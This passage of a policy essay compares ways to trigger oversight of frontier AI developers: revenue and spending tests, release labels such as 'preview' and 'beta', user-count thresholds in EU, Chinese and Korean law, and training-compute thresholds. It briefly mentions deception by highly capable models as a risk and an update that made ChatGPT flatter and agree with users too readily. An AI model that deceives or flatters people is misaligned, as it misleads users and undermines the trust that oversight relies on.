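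Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about the other objection, that as methods spread and costs fall, companies well behind the leaders might be able to build models that help people make biological weapons. A spending trigger would miss these companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading developers would still create special risks, such as sophisticated deception by the most capable systems, so rules for those developers would still be necessary even if no longer sufficient.

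They admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else. They suggest that a second set of rules might cover smaller firms if only a manageable number could build such models. Otherwise, they say, governments might consider strict limits on who may possess powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and probably fail without close international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to make critical infrastructure harder to attack. Their trigger is therefore a way to supervise the frontier, not a general answer to dangerous AI. A revenue trigger has the same limitation and also misses some frontier companies.

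### Two billion dollars a year and no revenue

The three tests give different results for a developer that spends investors' money and sells nothing. Calder, a hypothetical laboratory, has spent $2 billion a year on AI research for three years and has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but it has no revenue.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, large tier | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
|---|---|---|---|
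| Revenue needed | Over $500 million last year | Over $50 million in 36 months | None |
| Calder's revenue | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Spending needed | None | At least $1 billion in 36 months | Over $1 billion in a year |
| Calder's spending | $2 billion last year | $6 billion in 36 months | $2 billion last year |
| Do heavier duties apply? | No | No | Yes |

Calder has spent six times what the federal bill requires for the large tier, but it doesn't meet the revenue condition. It would have to report safety incidents under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. It would have to publish a report on its model only when it released the model. If it kept the model internal, it would never have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor or send the government regular summaries of its risks.

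Calder would stay in the lowest federal tier even if it spent $10 billion a year, while a competitor with $51 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending over three years would need a framework, an audit and registration. The competitor's duties are reasonable for a company of its size, but it is hard to see why Calder's should be lighter.

The revenue condition in the large tier does very little except exempt companies like Calder. Any company that meets the spending condition has already secured $1 billion, so it can afford an auditor. The condition might be meant to spare a publicly funded research project, but Congress could exempt such projects by name. Dropping the $50 million requirement would bring companies like Calder into the tier and leave the rest of it unchanged.

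The FRONTIER Act does not define "gross revenues", so interest might push some laboratories over its $50 million threshold even if they sell nothing. If Calder kept $2 billion in the bank at 4% interest, it would earn $80 million a year. If that interest counted as revenue, Calder would pass the threshold in about eight months. Passing California's threshold the same way would require $12.5 billion in the bank. If Congress keeps the revenue condition, the bill needs to define the term, because a safety duty should not depend on how a laboratory classifies its interest.

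### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence is a fairly close real counterpart to Calder. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started it with two colleagues in June 2024. They announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, and that the company would do nothing else until then. By late 2025 it had raised about $3 billion and had no product on sale. Its founders said that not selling products would make their work safer by protecting it from short-term commercial pressure.

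With no sales, the company would fall well below California's $500 million revenue threshold. It would also not meet the federal revenue condition, unless interest on its funds counted. The company has not published how much computing power its training has used. If it has never started a training run intended to exceed 10^26 operations, it is not a frontier developer, and neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act would apply to it.

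Ball and Ramakrishnan's test does not depend on a training run, but it might not cover the company either. Spread evenly over four years, $3 billion is $750 million a year, below their $1 billion threshold. The federal bill's spending condition is easier to meet because it adds up spending over three years, and at that rate the company would meet it after sixteen months. A better test for this kind of company would therefore have no revenue requirement, like Ball and Ramakrishnan's, and would count spending over three years, like the federal bill's.

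As the FRONTIER Act is now drafted, a single contract could turn a small developer into a large one. Suppose Safe Superintelligence had trained a frontier model, spent $1 billion and then licensed one of its methods to a chip company for $60 million. It would become a large developer under the bill at the start of the next month, even though its model, staff and computers hadn't changed. California would still treat it as a small developer.

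## Research previews, betas and product launches

A company can choose what to call a release more easily than it can choose its revenue. Software developers have long used *beta* for a version that outsiders try before it is finished. AI companies also call unfinished versions "experimental" or "preview", and finished ones "stable". These labels have already affected when companies publish safety documents.

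### ChatGPT's nine free weeks

OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, "to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses", and made it free "during the research preview". A million people signed up within five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

OpenAI started charging for ChatGPT on February 1, 2023, when it announced ChatGPT Plus, a $20 monthly subscription. In May, the bottom of the free version's page still read "Free Research Preview". An oversight duty triggered by the first payment would have begun nine weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and one triggered by dropping the label would have begun even later.

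OpenAI had grounds for calling ChatGPT a research preview, since it learned from users and updated the chatbot several times in the winter of 2022–23. But a system can be an experiment for its developer and an everyday tool for the public at the same time, so the word "preview" is a poor guide to how many people a fault could hurt.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card, a safety document that Google said it had postponed because the release was "experimental". The launch post, *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025), described the model as state-of-the-art on a wide range of tests. At first, only subscribers paying $19.99 a month could use it in Google's chatbot app, according to 9to5Google's *Google is surprisingly rolling out Gemini 2.5 Pro (exp) to free users*. Google opened it to everyone that Saturday.

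At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports, including safety test results, on all significant public releases of models more powerful than the current frontier (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it also promised to assess frontier models before deploying them and to be open about the results.

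On April 3, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because it was an experimental release. According to TIME's summary of the explanation, Google released such models in a limited way to collect feedback and would publish a model card at the production launch. Doshi said Google had already run safety tests. By then, however, hundreds of millions of free users could use the model.

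The next day, according to Google's list of changes for developers, the company started selling access to a "preview" version while keeping the "experimental" one free. Both names included the date March 25, and PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* calls them essentially the same model.

| Date in 2025 | Label | Access | Safety information published |
|---|---|---|---|
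| March 25 | Experimental | App subscribers, and developers for free | None |
| March 29 | Experimental | All users of the app | None |
| April 4 | Preview | Paying developers as well | None |
| April 16 | Preview | Unchanged | Short model card |
| April 28 | Preview | Unchanged | 17-page document on specific tests |
| June | Generally available | Businesses can rely on a stable version | Longer technical report |

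The April 28 document concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. The longer report came last because Google's policy, stated in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), was to publish one technical report per model family, after general availability.

It matters whether Google delayed the tests or only the report. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, thought that Google might not have finished testing, or might have adopted a policy of withholding results until every user had the model (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google maintained that it had tested the model internally before release. It later told TIME that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, received the model only after March 25, so at least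 one outside check came after the public had access. Outsiders had only Google's word about the internal tests, and a report published on the first day would have let them examine that claim.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul pledge. In the letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, they argued that calling a public model experimental "does not absolve Google of its safety obligations". They asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments.

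That reply is compatible with the Seoul pledge, which set no deadline for the public report. It is harder to reconcile with the White House pledge, which covered "public releases", because Google had given this model to the public while advertising that it beat its rivals.

### When companies now promise to test and report

Google's current policy would require it to test a model like this before the experimental release. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to assessing a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities "prior to the first external deployment." It defines external deployment as any release outside Google and makes no exception for experimental models. Google may skip the assessment for a small, private release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. If Harrow had the same policy, it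 could skip the assessment for its invited testers in month 8 but not for its free preview in month 10.

Google has to reassess a later version only if it is materially more capable. Declaring an unchanged model generally available therefore doesn't require new tests. That is sensible, since a change in release status doesn't affect what the tests measure.

The framework covers publication in much less detail. If a model reaches a critical level of capability and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to inform the appropriate authorities. Google does not promise the public a report by any date. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, found that the policy still relies on Google's own judgment, with limited external accountability.

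Google has recently done better than this policy requires. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is dated November 2025, the same month as the model's release, and Google published a separate report on severe risks that month. The change mattered because Gemini 3 Pro was apparently never released to developers as a finished product. Google's list of models shows only a preview version, which the company has shut down. Under the policy Google had applied to Gemini 2.5, a technical report was due after general availability, so Gemini 3 Pro might never have required one.

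According to the same page, developers may use previews "for production" (in live products), and previews usually cost money. Experimental models are typically unsuitable for production. A business can therefore buy what Google calls a preview and build on it, but Google may give as little as two weeks' notice before withdrawing it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's main policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, also applied to frontier models before outside release. This leaves room for dispute about which models count as "frontier". When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that month, it said it would not publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model", as Kahn and Nolan describe. It explained that its reasoning models did better on many tests. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published a safety evaluation.

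Anthropic has relied more on changes in capability to trigger oversight. The 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one the company had fully assessed. The 2026 version added public risk reports every three to six months, so some reporting now happens whether or not Anthropic launches anything.

None of these three policies makes the first payment a trigger. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies and finds that every policy in its original 2024 comparison used capability thresholds. A policy can trigger at the right time and still require too little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that the frameworks "have weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear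 rules about who decides.

### Previews for $200 a month

Several of OpenAI's releases in early 2025 had nearly the same buyers and price, so they are a useful check on whether releases that are paid for and labeled as products get more scrutiny than free previews. Operator was an agent that used a web browser for tasks like ordering groceries. Deep Research searched the web and wrote reports, and GPT-4.5 was a large general-purpose model. All three were initially available to subscribers of ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month.

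The table also includes GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Developers pay for these by the *token*, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word.

| Release | Label | First outside users | Price | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Research preview | Pro subscribers in the US | $200 a month | Same day |
| Deep Research, February 2025 | None | Pro subscribers | $200 a month | About three weeks later |
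| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Research preview | Pro subscribers and paying developers | $200 a month, or $75 per million input tokens | Same day |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | None | Paying developers | $2 per million input tokens | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Preview | Selected organisations | Free credits, then $25 per million input tokens | Same day |

In these five cases, only the systems labeled previews had safety reports on release day. Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't fit that pattern. Five releases from two companies can't establish a rule, but they show that neither charging for a system nor releasing it without a preview label guarantees a safety report.

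Even within one company, price did not predict scrutiny. Pro subscribers paid the same $200 for Operator and Deep Research, but OpenAI published the report on Deep Research only when it extended the tool to cheaper subscriptions.

Capability explains the Mythos release better. Anthropic restricted the model because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to large technology companies and to organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair their systems first. It also published a long system card reporting its tests, although most readers could not use the model. In June 2026, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public.

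Two of the paid previews also never became finished products under their own names. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from developers in July 2025 and closed Operator's separate site that summer after moving its abilities into another ChatGPT feature. No rule like the one against prolonging drug trials limits how long an AI company can sell a preview.

### The legal meaning of "deploy"

American frontier AI law avoids most of this trouble because it does not use the companies' labels. California's SB 53 defines *deploy* in almost the same words as the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act. Giving outsiders access to a model counts as deployment unless the access is "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. A developer must publish its report before or when it deploys the model, so a preview that fits the exclusion needs no report.

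A developer could try to argue that the exclusion covers a public preview. OpenAI said it launched ChatGPT to learn from feedback, and Google gives gathering feedback as a reason for its experimental releases. If a developer's stated purpose were enough to qualify, the exclusion would cover almost any preview.

That reading is hard to sustain. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a cover letter is using the model, and whatever the developer learns from the conversation is a by-product. "Primary" also means that some interest in feedback is not enough. Google undermined any such argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro when it said it had released the model for free to get it "into more people's hands asap". The legislative history also weighs against that reading. In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described SB 53, then still a bill, as requiring a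 transparency report "for each released model".

Cases between private testing and a public launch are harder to classify. Suppose Harrow recruits 5,000 volunteers who spend an hour a week on set tasks, and lets them use the model for their own work the rest of the time. Harrow might honestly consider this an evaluation, even though most of the activity is ordinary use. Payment would be useful evidence, because a person who pays $200 a month for an agent that orders groceries is buying a service, whatever the developer calls it. Legislators could clarify the boundary by ending the exclusion once anyone can sign up, testers pay, or testers use the model mainly for their own purposes.

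A small release can also be a deployment. The organisations with early access to Mythos used it to find flaws in their own software, so they were using the model rather than evaluating it. For sensitive releases like this, the FRONTIER Act lets the developer postpone the public report until a wider release if confidentiality obligations cover the deployment for security reasons. The developer must still give the report to the Department of Commerce at once.

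Moving a model from preview to general availability would not by itself require a second report under the bill. The developer would have to report again only for a new model or a "substantial modification", such as a new feature or the release of the weights, that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

Under these definitions, Google would probably have had to publish a report on March 25, 2025, if SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act had been in force and Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed 10^26 training operations. Google has not disclosed how much compute it used to train the model. The federal bill allows a penalty of up to $1 million per day of violation, so a 22-day delay could have cost Google up to $22 million, or about half an hour of its parent company's 2024 revenue. A precise definition removes the excuse for the delay, but a fine that small would not stop a company determined to launch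 first.

### Tesla's paid beta

The Bishop of Oxford, who signed the letter to Google, asked TIME readers to imagine a carmaker inviting the public to experiment with a vehicle and report back when the brakes failed. Tesla had already sold customers unfinished driving software, though it told them to stay ready to take control.

Tesla began selling an option called Full Self-Driving in 2016, years before the main software existed. In October 2020, it gave a small group of customers a beta version that could steer, turn and stop on city streets. In November 2022, it opened the beta to everyone in North America who had bought the option, which by then cost $15,000, or up to $199 a month by subscription. Tesla then counted part of the product as delivered and recorded $324 million in deferred revenue, although the software was still labeled "Beta" on the car's screen.

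In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars equipped with its Full Self-Driving Beta software. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had found that the software could go straight from a turn-only lane, pass a stop sign without fully stopping, or enter an intersection on a yellow light without due caution. It could also respond poorly to changes in the speed limit. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to the recall, and fixed the cars with a free software update. The company said it knew of no injuries or deaths linked to the problem. Federal law on vehicle defects covers cars on the road whether or not their software is finished, so the beta label did not exempt Tesla.

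The software's classification mattered more than its label. Engineers rank driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and at Level 2 the human must supervise constantly. California requires permits for self-driving cars starting at Level 3. Tesla told the DMV that its software was Level 2, so its customers didn't need permits. A company testing a more automated car needed one even with a trained employee at the wheel and no passengers. Customers who had paid $15,000 for Tesla's software were therefore subject to less oversight than professional testers.

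That arrangement depended on customers paying attention, and other people on the road had no say in it. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. By then, Tesla had replaced "Beta" with "Supervised" in the product's name.

California's case against Tesla was about how the company marketed its cars. In July 2022, the DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", since the cars could not drive themselves. Tesla pointed to its warnings that drivers had to stay alert. In December 2025, the DMV adopted a judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state, but the DMV gave the company time to change its advertising first. In February 2026, the DMV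 announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and would avoid a suspension.

Buyers spent thousands of dollars partly because of the product's name, so it made sense for payment to trigger a duty to describe the product honestly. But the beta would have been just as dangerous to pedestrians if Tesla had given it away. An AI company that sells a research preview should likewise have to tell its customers frankly what is unfinished, and to protect everyone else by running the same safety tests it would run on a finished product.

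## Number of users

Some laws are based on the number of users instead of labels or prices. The European Union, China and South Korea all have rules that depend partly on how many people use an AI service, and free users count as much as paying ones.

### How to count users

Lawmakers first have to decide who counts as a user. Registered accounts are easy to count, but the total keeps growing even if most people have stopped using the service. Active users are a better guide to exposure, though their number depends on the period over which they are counted. A million average daily users could be a million people who use a chatbot every day, or 30 million who each use it once a month.

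Averages smooth out brief spikes but delay the trigger for a growing service. Suppose a chatbot has 20 million users in its first month and gains 10 million every month. It passes 45 million in its fourth month, but its average since launch reaches 45 million only in its sixth, when it has 70 million users.

Companies usually report their own user numbers, because only they have the records. The law has to specify whether duties begin when a service passes the user threshold or only after a regulator makes a decision.

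| Rule | Who counts | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Monthly users in the EU, averaged over six months | 45 million | The Commission designates the service, which has four months to comply |
| EU AI Act | Registered business users in the EU | 10,000 | The Commission may give the model's provider heavier duties |
| China's rules on human-like chatbots | Registered users, or monthly active users | 1 million, or 100,000 | The provider must submit a safety assessment |
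| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Daily users in Korea, averaged over three months | 1 million | A foreign company must appoint a local representative |

### Which harms grow with the audience

A fault in an AI system does more damage when more people use the system. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in a million conversations. If 10,000 people each have ten conversations a week, this happens about once every ten weeks. With 1.2 billion users, it happens about 12,000 times a week. In April 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it had made the chatbot flatter people and agree with them too readily.

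The effect of persuasion also grows with the number of users. A chatbot that changes one vote in a thousand changes ten votes among 10,000 users but 45,000 among 45 million, which could decide a close election. Emotional dependence also affects more people as a service grows, but the harm depends on who the users are and how long they stay, so a companion app with 200,000 lonely teenagers may do more damage than a translation app with 50 million users.

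The number of users is a poor guide to the risk of deliberate misuse. A larger audience probably includes more criminals, but if anyone may sign up, a criminal can open an account on a service with 500 users as easily as on one with 500 million. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a single user could do great harm, so testing for that danger should begin before the service becomes popular.

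### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, reserves its heaviest duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. A search engine's users are people who submit a query and see results, with or without an account. Companies must publish their average number of monthly users at least every six months.

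OpenAI declared 41.3 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to March 2025, just below the threshold. In October 2025 it declared about 120 million, far above the threshold. The Commission then had to decide whether a chatbot was a search engine. In February 2026 it hoped to finish by the end of March, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026), but it did not designate ChatGPT until August 31. The new duties apply from January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, about fifteen months after OpenAI declared the higher figure.

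ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot in this category (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI must now assess and reduce the service's risks, including those to minors, users' mental health, elections and public security. It must also hire independent auditors and give approved researchers access to data. Most of these risks grow with the number of users, so that number is a fairly good trigger for these duties.

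Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's latest declared user count, 159.1 million, includes only people who use its search function. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every night about a divorce might never search the web, and so would not be counted. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and it is unclear how far the new duties cover ordinary conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function anyway, because the law also covers systems related to the search engine. If they are wrong, the number of search users will have triggered duties that largely don't apply to the conversations most likely to cause dependence.

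### Ten thousand business users

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can decide that a model has systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations. The number of users is one of several criteria for that decision, which are listed in Annex XIII.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market due to its reach once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The number of registered end users is a separate criterion, for which the Act sets no threshold. Reaching 10,000 business users doesn't by itself mean that a model is classed as posing systemic risk, because the Commission also considers other factors, such as the model's size, test results and autonomy.

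The Act does not define a business user. If the term means a company, a developer needs 10,000 corporate customers. If it means a person with a work account, one large employer could be enough. OpenAI easily passes on either reading. Its *Scaling AI for everyone* reports more than 9 million paying business users worldwide in February 2026. *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026) reports more than 2 million business customers by July, only 0.5% of which would need to be in the EU. The ambiguity matters more for a small developer that sells 12,000 accounts to three banks, because it would pass only on the second reading.

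### China's second check on companion chatbots

China's rules on human-like chatbots took effect on July 15, 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual friends and partners. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't offer this kind of interaction. Emotional dependence was one of the main concerns behind the rules, according to Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026).

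China requires providers of AI companion and emotional interaction services to submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Major technical changes and national security risks also require one. The user thresholds in Article 22 of the final text (translated by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, 2026) are the same as those in the December 2025 draft (published by Huanqiu).

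China's threshold of 100,000 users is about one in 14,000 people in China, whereas the DSA's 45 million is about one in ten people in the EU. China can set its threshold so low partly because it requires less than the DSA does, only an assessment that the local internet regulator reviews in writing. The assessment must cover users' ages and how long they use the service, which helps identify small apps with heavy use that a user count alone would miss.

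Everyday protections do not depend on the number of users. A provider with only a hundred customers must still remind people after every two hours of continuous use that time is passing, and it may not offer virtual partners to minors. Fines reach only about $30,000, but regulators can shut a service down in serious cases, and app stores must check that a provider has completed its assessment before listing its app.

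### South Korea's choice of revenue or users

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires some foreign AI companies without a Korean office to appoint a representative there. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a company needs one if it meets any of these tests:

- its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won, or about $662 million;
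- its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won, or about $6.6 million;
- it averaged at least a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year.

A company fined for disobeying certain government orders may also need a representative. According to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026), the representative answers the government's questions and handles safety reports. A company that fails to appoint one risks a fine of up to 30 million won, about $21,000, though the government is generally not imposing fines during the law's first year.

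The user test can apply before a company earns anything. If Harrow's month 1 is a January, its free preview opens in October. If a million Koreans use it each day from then through December, Harrow needs a representative in January, a month before it starts charging. Under the AI revenue test, the duty would begin a year later.

*South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, objects that the thresholds spare "all but the largest global tech giants". That is fair for the thresholds on total revenue and daily users, but not for the one on AI revenue. A company would reach that threshold, $6.6 million a year, with about 27,500 people paying $20 a month.

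### Eleven in twelve ChatGPT users

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers in early December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). A rule that protected only paying customers would leave out roughly 92% of ChatGPT's users, or 1.1 billion people.

This share is approximate. Kowalski (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans* that the 100 million includes both consumer and business plans, and OpenAI has not published the split. But even if every plan covered two people, 83% of users would pay nothing. The share was similar in February, when OpenAI had 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users among more than 900 million weekly users, so about 93% did not pay.

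If a law counts only paying customers, a widely used service can fall below its user threshold. If one in twelve of ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU paid, a count of paying users would come to about 13 million, far below the DSA's threshold of 45 million. To reach that threshold, 28% of them would have to pay. A trigger at the first sale would avoid this problem if the resulting duties protected everyone who used the service.

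Companies can also rank in opposite orders by users and by revenue. Anthropic disclosed about 40 million users and quarterly revenue of $17 billion, while OpenAI had quarterly revenue of $10 billion, according to 东方财富网's *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿 OpenAI新智能体Dots扩大服务范围* (2026). OpenAI had about thirty times as many users but earned less. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, many of which spend heavily on its coding tools. OpenAI would reach a user threshold first, which makes sense for a rule about persuasion but not for one about hacking.

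### Income from people who don't pay

Free users can still bring in money. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, defended advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, saying the company's mission was "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay" (Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026)). By August, advertising was bringing in $1 billion a year, according to the research firm Sacra. That is only about a dollar a year for each free user, and a small part of OpenAI's revenue.

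Advertising also weakens the distinction between paying customers and other users. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* that OpenAI has planned for tens of millions of people to take a cheaper subscription that includes ads. A company that sells ads has a reason to keep people talking for longer, whether or not they subscribe. A trigger based on charging users would miss a chatbot funded entirely by ads. The American revenue thresholds would cover it only once its income was high enough. The DSA counts users from the start, and will require OpenAI to publish a searchable record of the ads it shows.

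### Users the developer cannot see

When a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can count all the users. The developer may know the number of downloads from its own page, but one download can serve a million people or none, and anyone can pass on a copy. But a company that builds a chatbot on the model can count its own users, so the DSA's user threshold could be applied to that chatbot if it qualified as a platform or search engine.

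Counting each service's users separately can hide a fault that several services share. Suppose twenty companies build chatbots on the same open-weight model and each has 5 million users in the EU. Together they reach up to 100 million people, but none comes close to the 45 million threshold. If the model gives dangerous advice about medicines, all twenty chatbots may repeat it.

The same problem arises when a developer sells access to businesses. Apple has offered ChatGPT through Siri since 2024 and planned to add features that run on Google's Gemini, according to Particle's *ChatGPT Hits 900 Million Weekly Users as Paid Subscribers Top 50 Million* (2026). Apple can give hundreds of millions of people access to a model, but it counts as one business customer. It might not meet the AI Act's business-user criterion alone, while ten thousand bakeries that use a model to write menus would. Lawmakers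 could reduce this problem by requiring large business customers to tell the developer roughly how many people they serve.

### Passing the threshold too late

A user threshold applies only after many people have used the system. Regulators may still have time to act if the harm is gradual, such as growing dependence, but they have less time if a fault is sudden, especially when a service grows quickly. OpenAI announced that it had passed a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and ChatGPT gained roughly another 200 million weekly users by December. The EU figure behind ChatGPT's designation covers only the six months to March.

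The delay matters less for a company's later products. Once the Commission has designated a service, the DSA requires a new risk assessment before the company adds any feature likely to have a critical impact on the service's risks. When OpenAI replaces the model behind ChatGPT, the new model could reach a billion people within days, so regulators don't need to wait to see whether it becomes popular. A newcomer like Harrow has no record of popularity when its preview opens in month 10. China's approach, which requires a basic assessment at launch and another if the audience grows, is better for a first release.

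## Compute and capability thresholds

Before Harrow has any users, it knows how much computation it used to train its model and how the model performed in internal tests. Lawmakers can use either fact to trigger oversight months before the first sale. A *compute threshold* covers a model or its developer if training used more than a set number of operations. A *capability threshold* requires safeguards once tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon.

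### Counting training operations

A language model learns by guessing the next token in a text and adjusting its weights after each batch of guesses. A guess takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the adjustments takes about four more. So, roughly:

*training operations = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens*

If Harrow's model has a trillion weights and trains on 33 trillion tokens, its training takes about 2 × 10^26 operations (6 × 10^12 × 3.3 × 10^13).

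A regulator can check that figure against the hardware. Suppose each of Harrow's chips can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. Over four months, or about ten million seconds, one chip performs about 4 × 10^21 operations, so the run needs about 50,000 chips. If Harrow rented that many and reported only 5 × 10^25 operations, it would have to explain what the chips did the rest of the time. Heim and Koessler consider this a major advantage because the companies that rent out computing power can confirm its use without learning how the model works.

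Deciding which operations count is harder. The EU's AI Act counts computation spent on generating artificial training data and on *fine-tuning*, further training after the main run. Heim and Koessler would count only *pretraining*, the long first run on general text. In 2024 they noted that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation as pretraining, and that customers fine-tune models so often that measuring it each time would be impractical. Their advice looks weaker now because developers have since gained a great deal from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and which a count of pretraining alone leaves out.

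### A presumption in Europe, a definition in America

Harrow's model would pass the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations on about the sixth day of training. Harrow's duty to notify the European Commission starts earlier, because the two-week deadline runs from when Harrow knows the model will pass. It probably knows this once it has settled on the model's size and training data. The Act's duties on testing, incident reporting and security then apply.

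Harrow can contest the classification under Article 52 of the AI Act by arguing in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it. For example, Harrow might have used 10^25 operations on a method that failed and ended up with a model weaker than several harmless ones. Harrow bears the burden of proof, and the heavier duties apply if the Commission rejects its argument. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of the EU's legislature.

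SB 53 and the proposed FRONTIER Act both use the American threshold of 10^26 operations as part of their definition of a frontier model, and neither has a procedure for rebutting it. The lack of a procedure avoids disputes but leaves officials no way to correct an obvious mistake.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 figure in October 2023. It required developers to notify the government of planned training runs, describe their security, and share the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. California kept the number but requires its main public report only at release, so a trigger that applies early achieves little for that report. The Commission would hear about Harrow's model before month 1, while Californians would get a report in month 10.

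### Compute as a first filter

Because compute is a crude guide to risk, Heim and Koessler would use it mainly to decide which models to examine more closely, much as doctors use a cheap blood test to decide who needs a scan. Compute could also trigger temporary precautions, provided the developer can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary.

Training compute is a suitable basis for a threshold because developers can estimate it in advance, unlike test results or user numbers. It is also expensive, so a high threshold spares students and small companies without a separate exemption.

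No specific number of training operations marks the point at which AI models become dangerous. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as computation grows, while its practical abilities can jump. Early versions of GPT-3 were almost useless at arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when scores rose sharply. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for nearly right answers, but those answers may also be useless to someone who needs the right one.

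It is unclear whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Heim and Koessler see a reason to lower it as better methods let developers build more capable models with less compute. They also see reasons to raise it, if large models prove safer than people feared or if falling costs bring in many small developers who would struggle to comply.

### More ability from fewer operations

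*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that found better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in eighteen months and about 6 × 10^24 in three years. If the thresholds stayed fixed, training a model with that ability would fall below the American threshold within a year and below the EU's within three years.

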